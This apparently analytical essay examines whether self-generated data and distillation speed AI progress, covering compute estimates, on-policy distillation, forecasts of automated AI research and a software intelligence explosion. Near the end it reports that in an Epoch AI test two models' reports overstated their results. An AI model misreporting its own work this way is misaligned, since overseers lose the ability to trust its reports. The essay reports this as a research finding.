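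Theory gives no simple rule for the best division either. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning should get a small share at first and a larger one as the budget grows, because a weak base model learns little from it. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls, while pretraining always gets the most. Both papers suggest that more graded tasks are a poor substitute for a good base model.

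### The main constraint in 2022 and in 2026

In 2022 the main constraint was almost certainly compute. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that getting enough chips was the only major limit to scaling that developers had met. Fine-tuning data was useful, as InstructGPT showed, but OpenAI got it from about 40 contractors and could have hired 400 if labels had been its main constraint.

Later evidence also suggests that a strong base model needs few examples. Yang describes a 32-billion-parameter model that became competitive at reasoning after training on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with written-out reasoning. Training on the full pool of 59,000 gave no clear advantage. Yang concludes that the model already had this ability after pretraining. The weaker models of 2022 might have needed more examples, but they also had less ability for examples to bring out.

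The condition for much shorter timelines did not hold, so the commenter's milder forecast is the relevant one. Self-generated data still mattered, because reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts gave developers a productive new use for compute just as larger pretraining runs were becoming less attractive. This benefit differs from the one in the forecast, which would have come from no longer having to wait for annotators.

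By 2026 the answer varied by field.

| Kind of work | Main constraint in 2022 | Most likely constraint in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | Compute, and a good way to train reasoning | Compute and sufficiently hard tasks |
| Everyday questions and writing | Compute for better base models | Reliable judges of quality |
| Accounting, medicine and law | Compute for better base models | Records of the work, and tasks with graders |

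The last row has the most support from people in the industry. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that models would be as good at accounting, and at many medical and legal tasks, as they are at programming if developers had equally broad data for those fields. No experiment has tested this claim, but it is consistent with the fact that programmers left a public archive of code and tests while accountants left nothing comparable.

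willdepue goes further and says that AI companies in general are now limited by data more than by compute. Spending doesn't yet support that. Villalobos and colleagues expected that if data became the bottleneck, companies would start to spend more on it than on compute. willdepue puts payments to all outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year, well below the $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite for OpenAI's research compute alone. In accounting or medicine, though, data could be the main constraint while its share of the budget stays small, if nobody will sell the records or nobody has made them.

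## Whether smaller models of equal ability reduce the compute needed

If compute was the main constraint in 2022, the second premise of the LessWrong argument matters more than the first. That premise, that a self-improved model needs about ten times fewer parameters, probably rests on a side experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained two smaller versions of PaLM on the largest one's solutions. The experiment shows that using one of these smaller models takes less compute, but not that developers need less compute to build a more capable one.

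### Small models trained on a large model's solutions

All three models trained on the same solutions to GSM8K questions, which were selected by majority vote among the largest model's answers. The scores are for a single attempt at each test question.

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5.0% | 33.4% |
| 62 billion | 29.7% | 57.4% |
| 540 billion | 56.5% | 73.5% |

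After training, the 62B model narrowly beat the original 540B model, which has 8.7 times as many parameters, and the 8B model beat the original 62B model, which has 7.75 times as many. "About ten times" rounds both ratios up.

The student was able to beat its teacher because it learned only from solutions that had won a vote. On the test questions, a vote among 32 of the teacher's attempts scored 74.4 percent, much higher than a single attempt by the teacher and well above the student's score.

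The comparison is also between trained small models and untrained large ones. After training on the same examples, the 540B model scored 16 points higher than the 62B model, which scored 24 points higher than the 8B model. A developer who wanted the best score still needed the largest model. Huang and colleagues tested the small models only on school mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether they matched larger ones at anything else.

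### Counting the compute

Researchers usually estimate training compute as 6 operations for each parameter and each training token. Generating text takes about 2 operations for each parameter and each token generated. Google pretrained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens, so the largest model took roughly

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions. The model generated 32 solutions to each, of up to 256 tokens per solution, for a total of at most 61 million tokens. Fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples. The table assumes the same number of steps for the student and a generous 1,000 tokens per example.

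| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the 540B teacher | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining the 62B student on as much text | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Generating the solutions | at most 6.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Fine-tuning the student | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| One 256-token answer from the teacher | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| One 256-token answer from the student | 3.2 × 10¹³ |

(The estimate for generating the solutions leaves out the compute for reading the prompts, which is also tiny next to pretraining.)

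The first developer to get a 62B model that scores 57 percent has to pretrain both that model and its teacher. That takes about 11 percent more compute than pretraining the teacher alone, and the teacher could already do the task about as well. So the small model didn't reduce the compute needed to reach that score for the first time.

The saving comes later, because each token from the student takes 8.7 times less compute. A developer who pretrained the student for this purpose would have to generate about 300 billion tokens, or 1.2 billion answers of the maximum length, to save as much compute as it had used. If the student already existed, 200 million tokens would be enough. A company with millions of customers can generate more than either amount, so distillation makes good commercial sense.

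### What self-training saved the largest model

The last row of the results offers a better argument for a compute saving at the frontier. Forecasters use the term effective compute for training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a method cuts the compute needed for some ability to a quarter, Epoch AI would count it as a fourfold compute efficiency gain.

Self-training raised the 540B model's score by 17 points. On the same assumptions as before, generating the solutions and fine-tuning took about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.05% of the compute used for pretraining. The obvious alternative was to train a larger model. Going from 62B to 540B had added 26.8 points, or about 8.6 for each doubling in size. If that trend had continued, gaining another 17 points would have taken two more doublings, which would require about four times the pretraining compute on the same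 text.

That is a rough estimate from two models and one skill. PaLM gained far less on unfamiliar kinds of question, so the compute saving for a broadly capable model would be much smaller. The estimate also compares self-training with no fine-tuning. Human-written solutions would probably have raised the score too, so using self-generated data instead could save almost no compute, even if it saves annotators a lot of time.

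### Ability per parameter

Models of a given ability have certainly become smaller since 2022. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this with a ratio they call capability density:

ρ = N̂(S) / N

A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark score, divided by the number the model has. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To estimate the size of the reference model, Xiao and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how prediction error falls with size. They then used larger existing models to convert prediction error into benchmark scores.

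Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports a doubling time of 3.5 months in an updated analysis of 51 models released up to April 2025. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls almost elevenfold in a year.

A smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and better pretraining text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the formula above, a model with half the parameters and ten times the text takes five times as much compute to train. Overtraining a small model in this way saves compute overall only if enough people use it.

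The densing law is also poor evidence for self-generated fine-tuning data, because Xiao and colleagues measured models before fine-tuning, though they add that some developers mix fine-tuning data into pretraining. They did compare several compressed models, made by distilling larger models or removing parts of them, with the originals. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. Xiao and colleagues suspect the others had too little training after compression.

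Some abilities, such as recalling obscure facts, don't compress into smaller models at all. Models can't work out such facts by reasoning, so they have to store each one, and earlier research suggests that they can store about 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 100 open models with known release dates on facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions. At a given size, newer models recalled no more of these facts than older ones, and the improvement predicted by the densing law was far outside the margin of error. A small model can therefore match a large one at school mathematics but recall far fewer facts.

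### Catching up with the frontier

The training compute behind each model is a more direct measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each of a series of ability levels. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed for a level fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median, or 60 with the author's weighting of the levels. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

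These figures measure catch-up progress, or how models reach an ability that some model already has. Distillation makes catching up seem to take less compute than it did unless the estimate includes the teacher model's compute, so a forecast of frontier progress can't simply use the catch-up rate.

Small models have nevertheless stayed close behind the best models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored slightly higher in June 2024 than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on hard science questions and in users' ratings. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, about 67 times as many, though OpenAI has never published the number. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for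 particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

Open-weight models of any size, which anyone can download, have not caught up with the best closed models either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with about three months in an October 2025 estimate. If distillation were a cheap way to reach new levels of ability, some of these developers would probably have overtaken the best closed models by now. They have instead stayed a few months behind, which is impressive given how much less most of them spend.

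### Marking the student's own attempts

Distillation itself has improved since PaLM. In the older method, the student copies complete solutions by the teacher. It never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher seldom makes the same ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which the student writes the attempt and the teacher marks every token. The penalty for a token is

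log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)

where π is the probability each model gives the token after the same preceding text. If the student gives a word a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 5 percent, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If they agree, it is zero. The training text is self-generated, but the judgement in it comes from another model.

In one example, a question about ice cubes in a frying pan looks like arithmetic, and the student treats it that way, but the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The teacher penalises the phrases that led to the wrong answer but not the answer itself, because it follows from that reasoning. Checking only the final answer could not have located the mistake.

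Thinking Machines Lab began with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60 percent on AIME 2024 after training on a teacher model's solutions to 400,000 prompts. Further training, in which the teacher graded the model's own attempts at about 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70 percent. By extrapolation, training on the teacher's solutions alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70 percent and 9 to 30 times as much compute, with the higher figure including the compute used to generate those solutions. Alibaba's Qwen team had reported a similar advantage over reinforcement learning, with the teacher-based method scoring 74.4 percent after 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning scoring 67.6 percent after 17,920.

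None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab based its compute estimates on a 32B teacher, but the run itself used a fully trained 8B model as the teacher because it worked slightly better. The student was the same size as its teacher, so the experiment shows a reduction in training compute but not in parameters.

### How far students trail their teachers

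This marking method, known as *on-policy distillation*, does not make small students as capable as a larger teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used it to train three Qwen3 models with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, once with long reasoning before the answer and once without. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Reasoning first? | Before | After | Share of teacher's score |
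|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | No | 42.7% | 54.9% | 92% |
| 1.7B | No | 29.4% | 44.0% | 74% |
| 0.6B | No | 4.8% | 32.8% | 55% |
| 4B | Yes | 53.2% | 65.1% | 76% |
| 1.7B | Yes | 35.8% | 39.2% | 46% |
| 0.6B | Yes | 23.8% | 29.4% | 34% |

The students' shares of the teacher's score are lower with reasoning partly because the teacher itself scores 85.7 percent with reasoning and 59.5 percent without. On AIME 2026, the hardest benchmark, the two smaller reasoning students scored at most a tenth as high as the teacher.

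Most of the improvement came from problems the student could already solve occasionally, and at most an eighth came from problems it had never solved in 32 or 48 attempts. This resembles the reliability gains from reinforcement learning, even though the student had a better model grading every word.

The reasoning students also began to run on without finishing. The teacher gave a high probability to ending the reasoning where a student had already ended it. When a student ran on, the teacher almost never gave a high probability to stopping at any point, so the student got no training signal to stop. The smallest model often reached the right value early, then kept writing until it ran out of space without giving an answer. This result comes from very small models, and better methods may well fix the problem.

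A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest teacher was the least effective one for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The best teacher was more advanced than the student but close enough in ability for the student to learn from it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that when small students are trained to copy solutions, they often learn more from the shorter reasoning of a smaller teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older proposal to put a medium-sized model between the teacher and the student. That may work, but it requires training another model.

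### Changing few parameters does not make a model small

The phrase "parameter-efficient fine-tuning" can cause confusion here, because it refers to changing few parameters and not to having few. The best-known method is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It leaves a large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many. Training adjusts only the numbers in A and B. The model still uses all of W to answer a question, so the compute per token is no lower than before.

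LoRA reduces training compute by about a third. Of the 6 operations per parameter and token, 2 process the text, 2 carry the error signal back through the model and 2 calculate how each parameter should change. LoRA skips the last 2 for the frozen weights. Fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2 percent as much compute as pretraining, so reducing it by a third would have saved about half a percent of the total. LoRA's larger benefit is that it uses less memory, so people can fine-tune models on fewer chips.

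LoRA can also perform worse than full fine-tuning. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, LoRA with a rank of 32 trailed it by 13 percent after training to copy solutions and by 6 percent after on-policy distillation.

### What developers can do with cheaper models

A small model can still help build a better one, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data both need very many attempts. The compute for 32 attempts by a 540B model is enough for about 279 by a 62B model. If the large model solves a hard problem in 4 percent of attempts and the small one in only 1 percent, the large model has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once and the small one a 94 percent chance. With a reliable verifier, the developer can keep the correct solution and train the large model on it. The advantage disappears on problems the small model can never solve, which become more common near the frontier.

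Prices have fallen along with size. Xiao and colleagues report that the price of the cheapest model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a drop of about 267 times. Some of that drop came from better software for running models rather than smaller models. Epoch AI argues that the extra cost of longer reasoning may not last, since the price of a given ability drops so quickly.

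Smaller models of equal ability could free a good deal of research compute, because final training runs take only a minority of it. Suppose 30 percent of a developer's research compute goes on filtering text, grading answers and other jobs that need a fixed level of ability. If a smaller model does those jobs with an eighth of the compute, the developer frees about 26 percent of its research compute. The rest of its research then gets about 1.4 times as much compute, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the eightfold saving on those jobs.

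Small models also reduce the compute needed for experiments, although the results don't always carry over to large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that cuts compute by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ operations and a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. Someone who tested it only at the smaller scale might reasonably discard it. A literature review by a University of Chicago team, described in a newsletter from Epoch AI, found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Developers can use small models to rule out many bad ideas, but they still need large runs to find out which of the others work at the frontier.

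## How much sooner advanced AI could come

The 2022 comment includes no figures for "slightly sooner" and "much sooner". Nobody can calculate the true figures exactly, but two illustrations, each using some assumed numbers, show what they depend on.

### Less time spent on data

Suppose fine-tuning data accounts for a share s of the time that progress takes, and self-generated data makes it k times faster to produce. Overall, progress then speeds up by a factor of

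1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The table sets k to 10 and applies the formula to a milestone that would otherwise be five years away.

| Share of time due to fine-tuning data | Overall speed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 5 months |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 16 months |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 38 months |

The share of time spent waiting for data, s, matters much more than how much faster the data arrives. If s is 10 percent, even instant data would raise the overall speed only to 1.11 times. Nobody has measured s, but it was probably small in 2022, when compute was almost certainly the main constraint. The formula also assumes that all other work stops while a company waits for data. A company that hires annotators while it builds its next data centre would save less time.

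Relative spending on data and compute may be a poor substitute for s. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that leading AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that oil is only about 1.5 percent of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

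Patel is right that an input can be cheap and still be essential. But the 2022 forecast was about an input becoming easier to get, and for that purpose the small share is more informative. An economy that got its oil for a tenth of the price would be somewhat richer, even though one with no oil would collapse. If data's share of time matched its share of spending on Greenblatt's guess, making it ten times faster to produce would speed up progress by between 5 and 9 percent. (Money is an imperfect guide to time, of course, because a company can lose months to a bad grader that was cheap to build.)

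### A one-off saving in compute

The other illustration starts from a figure Greenblatt gave in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), that fourfold effective compute is worth around half a year of progress. The smaller PaLM model that beat the original large one took 8.7 times less compute to run. If that had been a saving in the compute needed to build frontier models, it would have been worth

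6 months × log 8.7 / log 4 ≈ 9 months

That is a generous maximum, since developers still had to build the large model first. The saving also depends on how fast effective compute is growing. Greenblatt's figure implies that it grows 16-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold growth in training compute and a tenfold gain from better methods imply 50-fold growth, which would reduce the saving from nine months to less than seven. The saving would be 11 months at the low end of Epoch AI's range for better methods and a little under 5 at the high end.

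A one-off saving of this kind brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a lasting speedup saves more time on distant milestones than on near ones. If progress became permanently 10 percent faster, a milestone five years away would arrive about 5 months sooner and one ten years away about 11 months sooner. The lasting speedup would save more than a one-off gain of nine months only for milestones more than about eight years away.

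If self-training puts every new model nine months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, the result is a one-off shift. The whole trend moves nine months earlier but gets no steeper. For the pace to change, the gain has to grow from one generation of models to the next. Song et al. found that one version of the generation-verification gap grows with pretraining compute, which gives some reason to expect such growth, although the plateaus in repeated self-training are evidence against it.

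### Gains that the trend already includes

Greenblatt's 2025 post responds to the argument that AI's abilities would jump suddenly once companies had better environments for reinforcement learning. People who made this argument said companies had scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments because good ones were hard to get quickly. Greenblatt agrees that environments will get better and that this will matter a lot. But companies had been acquiring better environments in late 2024 and 2025, so the recent trend already included their effect.

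More generally, Greenblatt thinks a steady trend in AI consists of many hard-won advances, each of which can look like a break with the trend to the people working on it. Progress would slow without them, so we should expect to see promising new sources of data if the trend is going to continue. Greenblatt counts perhaps two real breaks in about 20 years: large-scale deep learning, starting with the image classifier AlexNet, and maybe the scaling up of pretraining, starting with GPT-1. That is roughly one a decade, so a third within a few years is possible but less likely than not.

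One objection Greenblatt considers is that companies may have only just begun to take environments seriously, so the trend doesn't yet reflect their effect. Greenblatt replies that the extra effort has to come from other work that was probably almost as useful, and that companies were already shifting effort between projects while the trend formed. Another objection is that companies may have been botching their largest training runs and be about to stop. Greenblatt expects them to keep botching some, since they are always moving to bigger and less familiar clusters of chips. In any case, a company that kept failing at one scale could train at a quarter of it until it had solved the problems, so botched runs are unlikely to set it back by more than a factor of four in scale, or half a year.

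The remaining objection about a hidden advance concerned OpenAI. Its model had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and was rumoured to have used a new way to verify answers. Greenblatt guessed that the method was worth less than three months of progress in software engineering, and pointed out that Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without it.

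One commenter was suspicious of any argument that the trend already includes everything, because the companies have too few people and too little capacity to test all their ideas and may well leave a good one unused for years. Another noted that the trend Greenblatt relies on covered only about two years. Both points are reasonable and make a departure from the trend more likely in either direction.

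Self-generated data can speed up progress without giving forecasters a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, because the trend they extrapolate may already include its effect. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on some scale, and 3 of those points come from self-generated data. A gain of 30 points takes 3 years, but would take 4.3 without the data, so the data brings the date forward by about 15 months. A forecaster who already extrapolates 10 points a year still has no reason to change the date. The 2022 commenter was revising a forecast, so only the gains missing from the earlier trend count, and those were probably larger in 2022 than in 2025.

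### AIs that build their own environments

Self-generated data could speed up progress more if models also built the tasks and graders. In a 2025 post, Greenblatt accepts that this could produce a feedback loop, in which better models build better environments, which train still better models. But he expects the effect to build up gradually, because models will help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone.

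In the post, Greenblatt guesses that human engineers need a few days to create a good new class of environment. A model would therefore need an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person at least 24 hours, which Greenblatt expected in about three years. The evaluation organisation METR measures this ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate.

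That date now looks too late. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80 percent time horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Going from 3 hours to 24 takes three doublings. Greenblatt estimates that the 50 percent horizon doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. If the 80 percent horizon grows as fast, it will reach 24 hours in early 2027, more than a year earlier than the 2025 estimate.

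However, being able to finish day-long tasks may not be enough. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, Greenblatt explains that models do exceptionally well on large software tasks when the results are easy to check, because they can write tests and keep correcting their mistakes. Greenblatt is unsure whether building RL environments is such a task. It isn't easy to verify that an environment is reasonable, and nobody seems to know how much harm it does if a fair number are flawed.

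By the time of the podcast, Greenblatt said this was already happening. In Greenblatt's account, environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and were using huge amounts of AI labour to build them. Greenblatt thought that removing the last two doublings of data from human experts would not have made a huge difference. Greenblatt also suggested that a company could get new tasks from its own AI research, without an outside supplier. When a model runs a real research experiment, it is often clear afterwards whether the experiment worked, so the company can turn the experiment into an environment and train the next model on it.

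Patel finds it hard to believe that experts matter so little, given how much AI companies pay them, and cites a news report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt proposes a comparison that could settle the question. One group would fine-tune a model with the best current methods, internet data and very little help from experts. The other would use 2024 methods and as many experts as it liked. Greenblatt expects the group with current methods to do quite well. Nobody has tried this yet, so his view remains an outside researcher's informed guess, and what AI companies choose to buy is evidence against it.

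A feedback loop that speeds up only the data can't accelerate progress for long, even if it works well. Suppose a generation of models initially takes 12 months, including 3.6 months to build environments, and each generation halves the environment-building time for the next. The first five generations then take 12, 10.2, 9.3, 8.9 and 8.6 months, which saves about 11 months in total, and no later generation takes less than 8.4. For progress to keep accelerating, the models also have to speed up the other work, such as designing and running experiments, so continued acceleration depends on how soon AI can do AI research.

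### Forethought's three phases

In September 2026, Forethought published a detailed argument about how data affects such a speed-up. It divides future progress into three phases. In the first, companies continue to scale up until AI matches people at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software inside a data centre while the amount of hardware stays about the same. In the third, AI learns the other jobs in the economy.

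| Phase | How data could slow it down | What Forethought expects |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns to do AI research | Too little good text for pretraining, and few examples of research judgement | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | No human data better than the best experts can provide, and no human explanations of new techniques | A slowdown, probably to no less than half speed |
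| AI learns other jobs | Few records of how people do them | AI able to do most work in competitive industries within about a year |

The 2022 forecast applies mainly to the first phase, where Forethought takes the data problem most seriously. Models have plenty of code to learn from but far less data that demonstrates good judgement about which experiments to run. If practice on one kind of task helps little with others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most of the work in AI research. Self-generated attempts don't remove this problem, because someone still has to set the tasks that the model practises on.

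Forethought says the second phase starts when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. People would still help then, because their strengths differ from the AIs'. Suppose people and AIs together do ten times as much thinking as people alone, and software progress depends about equally on thinking and compute. Software would then improve about 3 times as fast (roughly the square root of 10), and AI progress overall would be about twice as fast.

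This can continue without a growing supply of data, because better software needs less data and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Forethought therefore sees no serious problem with the quantity of data, but it identifies two other problems that would slow the explosion.

### Above the human-quality ceiling

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. A recording of an experienced researcher demonstrating how to design an experiment is close to this ceiling, and so is an environment in which a model has to rebuild complicated existing software. In the past, developers improved data mostly by throwing out material far below the ceiling and adding more material near it. Once AI is better than the best experts, developers can't collect better data from people, so AI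 has to make it from scratch. For example, it might think about a problem for a very long time and then train on the result.

Producing training data beyond human ability is harder but possible. An expert can already set a problem that no person could solve and then check a model's answer, as happens in mathematics. If the model solves the problem, it has produced data that no person could have written.

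Forethought argues that a shortage of good data would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. In its example, without the shortage, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the shortage, these steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months. Each would take 50 percent longer, but the second would still take only a quarter as long as the first.

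Forethought also gives a reason the effect might be the reverse. Better data may get gradually harder to find as data approaches the ceiling. Past progress would then already reflect that growing difficulty, and progress would accelerate more than the trend suggests once AI passed the ceiling and the difficulty stopped growing. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because collecting good data from people seems quite different from making it from nothing. It concedes that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for years, perhaps without any slowdown, which would suggest that the effect is small.

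### Techniques that no person has explained

The other problem is that an AI may have too little material to learn from when it works with new ideas. A language model learns about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code as well as from the original paper. When an AI invents something equally important, none of that material exists yet. An AI that matches human researchers at working with today's methods might therefore fall behind them at working with its own inventions. Forethought calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

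People learn from far less data than language models, which by Forethought's count train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever takes in. An AI could write the missing tutorials itself, but that takes compute, and synthetic text is often less useful than human text. It could also find training methods that need fewer examples. Once it has those methods, new techniques will no longer take extra resources to adopt, so Forethought expects this slowdown to end too. Until then, companies will either spend those resources or avoid some promising techniques, and either choice will slow progress.

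The same change would matter in the third phase. Forethought expects the explosion to produce methods that learn at least as efficiently as people do, and notes that experience could then be collected quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Getting companies to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors would be harder. Forethought expects many to agree if the trained AI works only for them, although employees, privacy law or mistrust could get in the way. In a competitive industry, a company may not be able to keep refusing for long after a rival has agreed.

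### How firm the premises are

The conclusion that progress still accelerates depends on the bottleneck lengthening each step by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, this assumption can be quite wrong without changing the result, because without the bottleneck the second step is four times as fast as the first. With the bottleneck, the first step takes six months, so the second would have to lengthen from one month to more than six before acceleration stopped.

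If the acceleration is already weak, the premise matters much more. Suppose the two steps would take 4 months and 3.5 months without a bottleneck. If the bottleneck adds 50 percent to the first and 75 percent to the second, they take 6 and 6.1 months, and progress no longer accelerates. The delay might well grow in this way, because a model's work gets harder to judge as it becomes more advanced. In the podcast, Greenblatt says that decisions about very large experiments are probably the hardest part of AI research to verify, since a company gets only a few attempts.

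Forethought says that some improvements work only when training runs keep growing, and that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion, but it classes the problem as a shortage of compute, not data. Its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea. Classing it as a compute shortage is fair, but the two shortages are hard to separate when AI has to make its own data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that generating data takes about 20 percent of research and development compute. If that share rose to 40 percent while total compute stayed the same, all other research would have a quarter less compute.

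Forethought also assumes that AI will find a much more efficient way to learn by working mostly on digital tasks, and that this method will work elsewhere. It notes that learning methods often transfer well even when trained models don't. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method learned both, and the transformer works for images and sound as well as text. These are good examples, but the methods are famous because they transferred, and nobody keeps a list of methods that worked on text and failed everywhere else. Current models are also not especially good at this kind of learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience.

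Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI first needs data to master the process of researching new models. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects money to solve the problem, saying "The market economy will find a way." They disagree partly about how much the need for data will slow progress, since Forethought also expects a slowdown and accepts that data might significantly delay the first phase.

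The trend these forecasts extrapolate is also uncertain. Forethought says that a large part of measured "algorithmic progress" may really be better data, as the experiments with yearly training recipes suggest for pretraining. If most of those gains came from filtering text that people had already written, they can't continue in the same way above the human-quality ceiling. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Forethought's limit of a twofold slowdown is therefore best read as a considered judgement rather than a measurement.

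### How other forecasts treat data

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the fictional leading company trains on large amounts of filtered synthetic data and also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. Both supplies of data grow in the story, and neither runs short enough to halt progress.

The group's later AI Futures Model turns such forecasts into equations. It includes compute, coding and research judgement but has no separate variable for data, so better data counts as part of better software. This simplification is sensible as long as data keeps improving at about its past rate. Subtracting a few months from the model's date to account for self-generated data would probably count the same gain twice. But if developers ran out of good human data and could not replace it, the model's date would be too early.

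Many things besides self-generated data can move a forecast. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt raised the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a bit below 30. The post gives several reasons: new models had beaten expectations, AIs had completed software projects that would take a person months or years, a large increase in training compute was coming, and models did much better with good scaffolding, the software that organises their work on long tasks. The success of reinforcement learning is part of the explanation, but Greenblatt does not list self-generated data as a separate cause.

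The median date for AI doing as well as people at AI research was early 2031. In the podcast, Greenblatt expected full automation around 2030 or 2031, followed by four or five years' worth of progress in one year. Without a large increase in compute, that would require about eight years' worth of improvements in algorithms and data. If that is right, automation coming a few months earlier or later would matter more than it sounds, because so much progress would follow so quickly.

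### The pace since 2022

Judging by the best scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the methods developed in 2022 for training a model on its own solutions don't seem to have sped up progress immediately. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. The best score began to rise faster only with the reasoning models of September 2024.

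Between September 2024 and June 2026, the best score on the index rose from 136.6 to 162.5, a gain of 25.8 points in 21 months. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year, and at that rate the same rise would have taken 52 months. If self-generated attempts account for the entire difference, they saved about two and a half years, which is a generous estimate.

Self-generated training data surely does not explain all of the faster progress of reasoning models. These models also write much longer answers when people use them, which raises their scores with no further training, and they learned from tasks and graders that people had built. Developers also shifted attention away from models without reasoning. GPT-4.5, in February 2025, was the last of these to set a record in its group, and it might have had better successors if companies had put the same effort into them. On the other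 hand, models without reasoning may also have gained from synthetic data, and the comparison would miss that.

### A test of inventing a training method

Whether AI can speed up AI research depends partly on whether it can invent new training methods. Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI asked leading models to find a new technique as good as one that people had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, is a form of self-training in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

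GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it achieved only 15 percent of the improvement that the human technique brings, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' reports overstated the results. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique and still did not fully solve the task. This is only one technique, and a model might do better with another. Still, in October 2026, models that could train on their own output were not yet good at inventing better ways to do it.

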